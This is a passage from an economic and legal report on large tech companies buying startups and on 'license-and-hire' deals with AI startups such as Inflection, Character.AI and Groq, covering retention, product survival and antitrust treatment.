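The two results are compatible because Berger and colleagues counted the startups' new patents, while Ederer and colleagues counted how often others used the old ones. A startup can stop inventing while others make more use of its earlier ideas. Fons-Rosen and colleagues found almost no average effect on citations, but they studied purchases across the American economy, while Ederer and colleagues studied eight technology companies with unusually wide influence.

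Ederer and colleagues also looked at whole technical fields. Patenting in a field had usually been rising before one of the eight companies made its first purchase there. It kept growing faster than in comparable fields only if more purchases followed. The eight companies' combined share of patents also grew with each purchase, so a field could become both more inventive and more concentrated.

Whether the acquired company is private or listed may matter too. The think tank ITIF (2026) describes research by Siti Farida and colleagues on 1,153 matched pairs of purchases by listed companies. Measures of innovation rose more, or fell less, when the acquired company was private than when it was listed. This supports the idea that small inventors and large sellers suit each other. But the research compares two kinds of purchase, so it doesn't show how the private companies would have done on their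 own.

### How many of the staff stay

Many buyers acquire a startup for its employees, but those employees often leave. Daniel Kim, a management professor at the Wharton School, used US Census Bureau data to compare employees who arrived through an acquisition with very similar people the same company had hired in the usual way. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kim said the acquired employees were twice as likely to leave, and that the effect was strongest among the best of them. They left even though buyers usually offer stock options that pay out over three to four years.

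Kim argues that acquired employees leave because they never chose their new employer. Someone who joined an online fashion startup might accept a move to Amazon but not to Walmart in Arkansas. Kim also found that more people left when the two companies had very different cultures, which he measured by comparing how entrepreneurial their employees' careers had been.

In the eight technology companies that Ederer and colleagues studied, almost 40% of acquired employees left within a year and more than half within three. The share who stayed for three years ranged from 44% at Microsoft to 56% at Apple. Some of these people would have changed jobs anyway, so the researchers compared them with the buyer's existing employees who had started work in the same year. The gap in retention was 44 percentage points at Facebook and five at Cisco. Their data come mostly from LinkedIn profiles, which people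 don't always keep up to date.

Inventors in biotechnology also tend to leave after an acquisition, according to *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010, and compared them with inventors at companies that were acquired later. This is a better comparison than one with companies that never attracted a buyer. Over the five years after a purchase, the share of inventors who left rose by 13.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The inventors' output of patents, weighted by citations, fell by about a third.

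Inventors who stayed did worse on average than those who left, but they became more productive if their earlier work closely matched the buyer's. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar difference in the drug industry. Only 22% of inventors moved to the buyer, and their patents fell by 30% over five years, while the patents of those who went elsewhere fell by less than 10%.

Verginer and colleagues use only patents to track where inventors work, so an inventor who becomes a manager at the new company and stops filing patents looks the same as one who has left. This probably exaggerates the number of departures, and it makes some inventors who do useful work seem unproductive.

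When employees leave after an acquisition, the buyer is worse off, but everyone else may benefit. Verginer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kim that found acquisitions significantly increase the rate at which inventors start their own companies. One purchase can therefore remove a startup and later help create several others. Ederer and colleagues found that citations to a startup's patents rose more when fewer of its employees stayed with the buyer, perhaps because those who left took their knowledge elsewhere. The same pattern could arise if buyers who mainly want the patents make less effort to keep the staff.

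High turnover also weakens talent hoarding, in which a company buys a team to keep it from a rival. If half the team leaves within three years, the rival can hire some of them. But AI moves so fast that delaying a rival by even a year may justify the purchase.

### Wider use or lost products

A purchase can bring a product to far more people. Acquired apps tended to become free and to ask for more permissions to use private data, according to *The Economic Impact of the DMA* (Affeldt, 2024), a presentation that draws on Affeldt's work on the Google Play Store. About half of the acquired apps closed. These were typically smaller and asked for less user data than the ones that survived.

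Whether users gain overall depends on how many people get the buyer's version and how much the original was worth to its own customers. Suppose 50,000 people use a note-taking app that is worth $100 a year more to each of them than they pay for it, or $5 million in total. A large company buys the app, closes it and adds its best feature to office software with 20 million users. If the feature is worth 50 cents a year to each of them, they gain $10 million a year. Users as a whole are $5 million a year better off, although the app's original customers have lost a product they valued highly.

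The result depends on what would have happened to the app without the purchase. If it would have grown to 300,000 customers, it would have been worth $30 million a year to them, so the purchase would leave users $20 million worse off. If it would have run out of money within months, its customers would have lost it anyway, so almost the whole $10 million is a gain.

Bottan and Gautier think many of the startups would have failed anyway, and ordinary failure rates make this plausible. Goldfarb and colleagues found that internet companies closed at about 14% a year after 1999. At that rate, 60% of a group of startups would be gone after six years, not much less than the two-thirds of products that disappeared after the five largest companies bought them. However, a startup that attracts an offer from Google or Apple is probably healthier than average, so more of these products might have survived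 without a sale than that rate suggests.

Some of the startups might also never have existed without the prospect of a sale. Bottan and Gautier cite Silicon Valley Bank surveys from 2019 and 2020, in which 50% to 60% of American, British and Canadian startups named an acquisition as their realistic long-term goal. This is rare direct evidence of what founders intend, but it doesn't show whether they would have given up without that prospect or whether they built anything different because of it.

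Products from older startups, and from those that had raised more rounds of funding, were more likely to survive a purchase. Gautier and Maitry suggest that such companies have more users and better-known names, which gives the buyer a reason to keep the product going. Customers of a very young startup face more risk of losing the product, because the buyer may want only the startup's technology or engineers. The founders can make a good profit from the sale even if the buyer closes the product immediately.

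## Case reports of deals that license the technology and hire the team

In a license-and-hire deal, whoever is left at the startup decides whether to keep its product, whereas in an acquisition the buyer decides. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have made license-and-hire deals with AI startups since 2024, and Meta has made a similar one.

### How the deal works

The large company licenses the startup's technology, usually non-exclusively, so the startup can keep using it and license it to others. The founders and the most sought-after staff resign and join the large company. The startup uses most of the license fee to pay its investors, and sometimes its staff. It keeps its name, customers and technology, but may have lost everyone capable of improving the technology. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, an article from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute,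 adds that the large company often makes a separate payment so that the startup won't sue over the lost staff.

A company that hires a startup's team also pays for a license because the startup owns the code, designs and trade secrets. Employees can resign whenever they like, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid people to join a competitor. But an engineer who rebuilt the same system for a new employer would invite a lawsuit, and the license removes that risk. Founders also have a reason to see their investors paid, since they may want venture money again for another company, as Haekens (2026) notes in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, a paper on competition law.

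The deal differs from an acquisition in several ways.

| | Acquisition | License-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | Required in the United States above a certain size, followed by a waiting period | Companies generally don't file, because they say they are buying neither shares nor assets |
| Shareholder vote | Normally required | The board may treat the license as an ordinary contract and hold no vote |
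| Speed | Months, sometimes years | Weeks |
| Staff payouts | The price covers every share, whether or not the buyer wants its owner | Depend on what the large company and the startup's board agree |
| Debts and lawsuits | Usually come with the company | Generally stay with the startup |

The difference in payouts matters most to ordinary employees. Suppose two engineers each own 0.1% of a startup. In an acquisition, both receive the same amount for their shares, even if the buyer dismisses one of them the next day. In a license-and-hire deal, the large company may give one of them a job and some of its own stock. The other keeps shares in a company that has just lost its founders, and gets cash only if the board decides to pay some out.

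### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection trained its own AI models and ran a chatbot. In March 2024, nearly all of its seventy employees resigned together to join Microsoft, which paid the startup about $650 million. Fridman (2026) recounts in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* that Inflection then appointed new managers, who changed its business, while Microsoft took up its old mission. According to Haekens, Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's technology and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Only two employees stayed. Inflection still exists and mainly licenses its technology to other companies.

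Investors reportedly received between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in, though the exact figures aren't public. Microsoft's $650 million payment can't account for this alone. Inflection had announced a $1.3 billion funding round in June 2023, and returning even 1.1 times that amount would take $1.43 billion, $780 million more than Microsoft paid. The difference may have come from cash that Inflection hadn't yet spent. The reported multiples may also include the estimated value of shares that investors kept, or they may be wrong.

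Even if these figures are right, this was a poor result for a venture fund. A return of 1.1 times the money after nine months is about 14% a year, but a fund that hopes to triple its money needs its most expensive investments to do far better. Investors had valued Inflection at $4 billion, and Microsoft paid about a sixth of that. The price suggests that Inflection had struggled to find a business of its own. The deal may still have done harm, because Inflection's team might otherwise have joined a competitor smaller than Microsoft.

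### Character.AI and Google

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Two engineers founded it after leaving Google, which they thought was moving too slowly. In August 2024 they returned to Google with about 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees, and Google paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive license to the company's technology. The fee was more than thirteen times the total of about $200 million that Character.AI had raised from investors.

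Haekens reports that the money bought out the investors and gave the remaining employees a one-time cash payment and shares in the restructured company, which they then owned and ran. Staff who stayed therefore did much better than one might expect from such deals. But the company stopped developing its own models because it couldn't afford to train them.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it deals with its creditors. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes Disney's $20 million offer as the price of a permanent, non-exclusive license, while Law360 describes it as the lowest acceptable bid in a planned auction, so the final sum could be higher. The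 offer is less than 1% of what Google paid, but this comparison exaggerates the decline because Google also got the founders.

In its bankruptcy filing, the company blamed its failure on high development costs. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Neither explanation mentions the Google deal, but a company trying to sell itself has little reason to point out that its best engineers left two years ago.

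High costs were a problem before the deal. The startup had raised $200 million but was competing with companies that could spend billions on computing, and it might have run out of money sooner without Google. Giving up its own models should have reduced its costs, but it still had to pay for computing every time someone used the chatbot.

Families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its product. In the best-known case, the boy died in February 2024, six months before the deal, so the founders' departure can't have caused his death. But a company with more money and experienced staff might have coped better with the legal costs and safety work that followed.

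The deal did affect how much money Character.AI had. Its debts of $50 million were less than 2% of the $2.7 billion fee, but most of the fee had gone to people rather than into the company's reserves. The founders' departure also left the company less able to develop a better or cheaper product. It probably failed for all of these reasons, and it isn't possible to tell from a single bankruptcy how much each one mattered.

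### Groq and Nvidia

Groq designs chips that only do inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer users' requests. The company says its chips use as little as a tenth of the energy of Nvidia's general-purpose chips. On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia would license its technology and hire several key people, including the founder, Jonathan Ross, and the president, Sunny Madra.

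The price of Nvidia's deal with Groq depends on which payments are included. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) attributes the widely quoted $20 billion figure to the head of an investment firm that owned Groq shares. Nvidia's annual report lists $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The other $3 billion or so was Nvidia stock for executives and staff, according to shareholders who are suing over the deal.

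Nvidia's accounts also suggest that technology was a small part of what it paid for. It recorded $2.5 billion of the price, or about 15%, as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, which is the part of a purchase price that a company can't assign to any separate asset. Under American accounting rules, goodwill includes the value of an experienced team, and a company can record it only when it has acquired a business. Nvidia therefore treated the deal as the purchase of a business for accounting purposes. Antitrust law uses different definitions, so this doesn't settle whether the deal was a merger, but it does weaken the case for calling it an ordinary license.

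Reports differ on how many people moved from Groq to Nvidia. A Korean news report by Kwon (2026), *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실* ("Legal battle over Nvidia's 'roundabout takeover' of Groq: shareholders claim 'billions of dollars in losses'"), gives 150 to 200 engineers. *Nvidia Groq Update*, a personal blog post by ossa-ma, gives about 550 people, or 90% of the staff. The first figure covers only engineers, which may explain part of the gap. The blog also says employees who moved were to receive cash for the shares they had already earned and Nvidia stock for the rest, with all the shares priced as if Groq were worth $20 billion.

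Nvidia announced a chip system based on Groq's technology, the Groq 3 LPX, in March 2026. Nvidia says in its second-quarter results that the system is now in full production. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that Groq plans to install these systems. Groq made this plan within a year of the deal, having previously tried to replace Nvidia's chips with its own.

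Customers may get more chips of this kind than Groq could have made, but they have lost an independent supplier. OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips, but the talks ended after the deal, and OpenAI later agreed to use a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators who wrote to Nvidia about the deal, argue that the non-exclusive license is worth little to anyone else because the people who would have improved the technology now work for Nvidia. Another chipmaker could license Groq's existing designs, but Nvidia, its main competitor, would already be improving them.

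The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which relies on a New York Times report citing two unnamed people. The department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc writes in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. A case would be difficult because the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and Groq is still legally independent. Nvidia has defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers.

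### The Groq shareholders' lawsuit

Two former Groq engineers who had owned shares sued the company's directors and a former officer in Delaware in October 2026. They allege that the board handed over Groq's technology and staff to Nvidia without a shareholder vote or any process aimed at getting the best price, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. They say the deal's structure cost ordinary shareholders billions of dollars. Groq rejects the claims and says the deal brought considerable value to its investors and employees.

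Part of the complaint concerns tax. When a buyer pays for shares, the money goes straight to shareholders. When it pays a license fee, the startup receives the money first and may owe corporate tax on it. If a buyer spends $200 million on all of a startup's shares, an investor who owns 10% receives $20 million. If the buyer instead splits the money as Nvidia reportedly did, it might pay $170 million as a license fee and give $30 million in stock to the people it hires. Federal tax of 21% on the fee would leave about $134 million, and the investor would receive $13.4 million of that.

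This example is close to the worst case. Startups usually have past losses that reduce their tax, and the investor still owns 10% of whatever remains. Buyers in ordinary acquisitions set aside stock for employees they want to keep, too. But it shows how shareholders could lose a lot even at a price that looks generous, and why they might object if the people who negotiated the deal were among those receiving the stock.

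Delaware law requires a shareholder vote on a merger or a sale of substantially all of a company's assets. Groq's directors can argue that a non-exclusive license is not a sale, since Groq keeps the technology. The plaintiffs argue that the deal left shareholders with a shell company. A Delaware court may therefore have to consider much the same question as the antitrust authorities, which is whether the deal was in effect an acquisition.

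### Other deals

The terms and results differ across four more cases. Most of the details come from Haekens and from a letter by Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three senators who asked the antitrust authorities to examine these deals. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports the terms for Mechanize, which are only proposed.

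| Startup | Large company and date | Sum | People hired | Fate of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | $25 million in license fees; another report says at least $330 million in total | Co-founders and about two-thirds of the staff | Only four people still worked there in August 2025 |
| Scale AI, which prepares training data | Meta, June 2025 | More than $14 billion for 49% of the company | Chief executive and a few top researchers | Still on sale, but Google and many other customers left |
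| Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and the research and development team | Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company the same month |
| Mechanize, which makes environments for training AI agents | Google, talks reported in August 2026 | About $1.5 billion (proposed) | Some specialists in testing and developing models (proposed) | Not yet affected when the talks became public |

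Adept's investors had put in $414 million. If the higher figure of $330 million is right and all of it went to them, they recovered about 80%. If Amazon paid only the $25 million license fee, they recovered about 6%. The $330 million and $25 million figures may cover different parts of the deal.

Scale AI's deal was partly an ordinary investment, because Meta bought a large stake. Most of its employees stayed, but the business suffered. Google, its largest customer, stopped working with it because doing so now meant sending data to a company half-owned by a competitor. Scale AI cut 200 jobs within weeks and ended work with 500 contractors. By December 2025 an investor was comparing it to a "gutted fish". A startup that sells to rival companies can therefore lose customers even if the team that serves them stays.

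About 250 employees remained at Windsurf after Google hired its leaders. For a few days they didn't know whether they would share in the money from the deal or still have a company to work for. Cognition then bought the business, including its coding tool. Windsurf had paying users and staff who could run the product, which probably made it easier to sell than a research company like Adept.

### Are these deals mergers under American law?

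American companies must notify the authorities of large purchases of voting shares or assets. Companies that make license-and-hire deals say they are buying neither. An employee isn't property, and a non-exclusive license leaves the technology with its owner.

Fridman argues that the law already covers these deals because the large company acquires the startup's most valuable assets, its business information and know-how. The authorities already treat such intangibles as assets when they order a company to sell part of its business, and they already review some intellectual property licenses. To distinguish these deals from ordinary hiring, Fridman suggests looking at how much money changes hands, how many people move, and how much the startup's business changes afterwards.

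Inflection meets all three conditions, since Microsoft paid $650 million, hired nearly everyone and left behind a company with a different business. Character.AI is a less clear case because the fee was much larger, but less than a quarter of the staff moved and the chatbot stayed in operation. At Windsurf, most employees stayed and the product continued under a new owner. A rule based on these factors would therefore need thresholds, and companies would presumably design their next deals to fall just below them.

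Warren and colleagues call the deals "de facto mergers" and want the authorities to block or reverse any that break the law. They cite a federal rule under which the authorities must ignore any device used to avoid notification and judge the deal by its substance. To apply it, the authorities would need evidence that the companies meant to avoid notification. Companies can say they wanted to move quickly, although part of the time they saved was the waiting period that follows a notification. Haekens cites a New York Times report in which people involved in the deals said one motive was to avoid regulators. Such statements would help only if the authorities could show the same motive in a particular deal.

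US authorities have investigated several of these deals without settling whether they count as acquisitions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals, and the Justice Department opened one into Character.AI's. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was looking closely at such deals and might issue guidance. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (Sokler, Barron and colleagues, 2026) reports that he saw no single rule for deciding when hiring a team becomes an acquisition.

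An FTC official has since suggested that the agency might count people as assets for notification purposes. In *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, an account of a panel discussion for antitrust lawyers, McKee and Alhorr (2026) report an objection from Ryan Quillian, a Covington & Burling lawyer who used to work at the FTC. Under one of the main antitrust statutes, human labor is not a commodity. The FTC also supports workers' freedom to change jobs, so it would be awkward for the agency to challenge a deal because too many workers had changed jobs. Fridman's version partly avoids this problem by counting the know-how as the asset, though much of that know-how is only in the employees' heads.

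A deal that nobody had to report can still be illegal, and the authorities can challenge it, but by then the staff have usually moved and the money has gone to investors. Haekens asks whether a court should, at that point, send engineers back to a company they chose to leave. Notification lets the authorities examine a deal while they can still stop it.

### European competition law

European authorities have been more willing to call these deals mergers. Under European Union law, a merger requires a lasting change of control, and a company can gain control of a business by acquiring some of its assets. The European Commission concluded that Microsoft had acquired everything needed to take over Inflection's market position, and that Inflection's move into a different business confirmed this. The German authority called the deal a "de facto takeover", and the British authority also treated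 it as a merger.

None of the three carried out an in-depth investigation. In Germany, this was because Inflection did too little business there. Europe's rules depend largely on a company's sales, and an AI startup can be worth billions while selling almost nothing. In response, Germany and Austria also consider the price of the deal, and Italy's authority can call in some deals below the usual thresholds.

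A 2023 judgment known as Towercast also lets national authorities challenge a purchase after it closes, if no merger authority has reviewed it and the buyer was already dominant. Haekens doubts that this will help much, because the authority would have to show that the only companies left in the market depend on the dominant one. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta compete with one another in AI, so one of them can absorb a startup and still face rivals that don't depend on it.

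Haekens also criticizes the Commission for apparently assuming that a merger is harmless if it adds less than five percentage points to the buyer's market share. If a company with 40% of a market hires the team of a startup with 1%, the increase is only one percentage point, even if the startup would have reached 20% in three years. The weakness of this argument is that most startups with 1% never reach 20%, and nobody can reliably predict which ones will.

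Large platforms are less able to keep such deals quiet in Europe. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers to report their acquisitions, regardless of the target's sales. Lucy Chambers, a lawyer on the panel, said this includes license-and-hire deals. The requirement informs the Commission but doesn't give it a new power to block deals.

### The defense of these deals

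Quillian and Laura-Lucia Richter, an economist at Google, made most of the arguments for license-and-hire deals on the panel that McKee and Alhorr describe. Richter said speed is the main reason for the deals. She also argued that a startup may not have the money to compete alone, and that if it does, the non-exclusive license leaves it free to carry on. The deals can also release employees from agreements that would have kept them from changing jobs. Google has made several such deals, so it has an interest in this argument.

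The cases support the first part of this defense better than the second. Character.AI couldn't afford to train its own models, and Inflection accepted far less than its earlier valuation. But the freedom to continue did little for Adept, which kept the rights to its technology but had only four employees left to develop it, or for Inflection, which changed its business.

Richter and Christopher Stanton, a Harvard economist on the panel, also doubt that large companies hoard talent to keep it from rivals. Stanton pointed out that people who join through an acquihire are about 25% more likely to leave in a given year than people hired directly. If 12% of direct hires left each year, about 15% of acquihired employees would. After three years, 61% of the acquihired employees would remain, compared with 68% of the direct hires, so the difference alone wouldn't help a rival much.

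Quillian also argues that investors need exits, so stricter rules could discourage them from funding startups at all. The payouts at Character.AI and Groq show that these deals can be very good exits. But requiring companies to notify the authorities of a deal doesn't forbid it. The first waiting period is normally thirty days, and most deals then go ahead. A request for more information can do more harm, since key employees may accept other offers during a long review.

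Haekens thinks the deals could drive investors away. Venture investors back particular founders, and their reason for investing disappears if the founders leave for a large company. The problem is less serious because investors in the reported cases mostly got their money back or made a profit, with Adept as the likely exception.

American Action Forum suggests that companies adopted this structure because the Biden administration was hostile to acquisitions. That may explain the 2024 deals, but the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals came in 2025, after that administration left office. Companies may have expected the authorities to stay strict, or they may have liked choosing which employees to take and leaving the debts and lawsuits behind. In the second case, the structure would remain attractive even if the authorities approved every merger.

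### Do founders now build teams to be hired?

Founders need a lasting product less if a large company will pay billions for their team. American Action Forum repeats a claim by Founders Forum Group, a network for entrepreneurs, that some AI startups are "optimise[d] specifically for talent acquisition". These startups supposedly hire from the best AI programs, publish research to build a reputation, raise a modest sum and wait for a large company to notice them. American Action Forum's account includes no count of such startups from either organization.

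In the best-known cases, the founders seem to have been trying to build businesses rather than to get hired by a larger company, though they may have been pleased to receive an offer. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in one round, and Adept raised $414 million. Character.AI had a popular product. Groq designed and sold its own chips, which is slow, expensive work that a team wouldn't need to do just to get hired.

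Mechanize comes closer. It started in 2025 and raised $9.1 million, and in August 2026 Google was reportedly discussing a deal worth about 165 times that amount. But Mechanize also makes something that AI companies need, and says its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. From the outside, it is hard to tell a small team with a useful product and a very ambitious plan from one that is waiting for an offer.

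These deals give founders an incentive to assemble a team rather than build a lasting product, and its strength depends on the odds of getting a deal. Suppose a founder believes that a strong research team has a 10% chance of a $1 billion deal within two years, while a lasting product has a 5% chance of creating a $2 billion company in eight years. Each plan is worth $100 million on average, but the deal pays six years sooner, so the founder assembles the team. If the real chance of a deal is 0.1%, that plan is worth only $1 million, and the founder would do better to build the product.

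A founder can't work out the chance of getting such a deal from the famous cases, because startups that received no offer don't appear in the news. There are seven completed cases: Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Scale AI, Windsurf, Groq and Enfabrica, a chip networking startup that made a deal worth more than $900 million with Nvidia in September 2025. The chance was 10% if seventy startups had similar teams, but 0.1% if seven thousand did. Small deals are also easy to miss, because companies generally don't report them to regulators and reporters have little reason to cover them.

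In these seven cases, large companies paid large sums for teams and sometimes left the product to survive on its own. The results for products range from Adept's near disappearance to full production of Groq's technology inside Nvidia. Seven cases can't show which result is typical, or what would have happened to these startups without a deal.

Employees may also limit the strategy. Stanton warned that startups could find it harder to recruit if candidates fear the founders will leave without them. He expects employment contracts to adopt something like investors' tag-along rights, which let a smaller shareholder join a sale on the same terms as a larger one. An engineer who saw what happened at Windsurf might ask for a share of any license fee before accepting a job. Founders who planned to leave with a few colleagues would then have to promise part of the money to everyone else, which would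 make the team more expensive to assemble.
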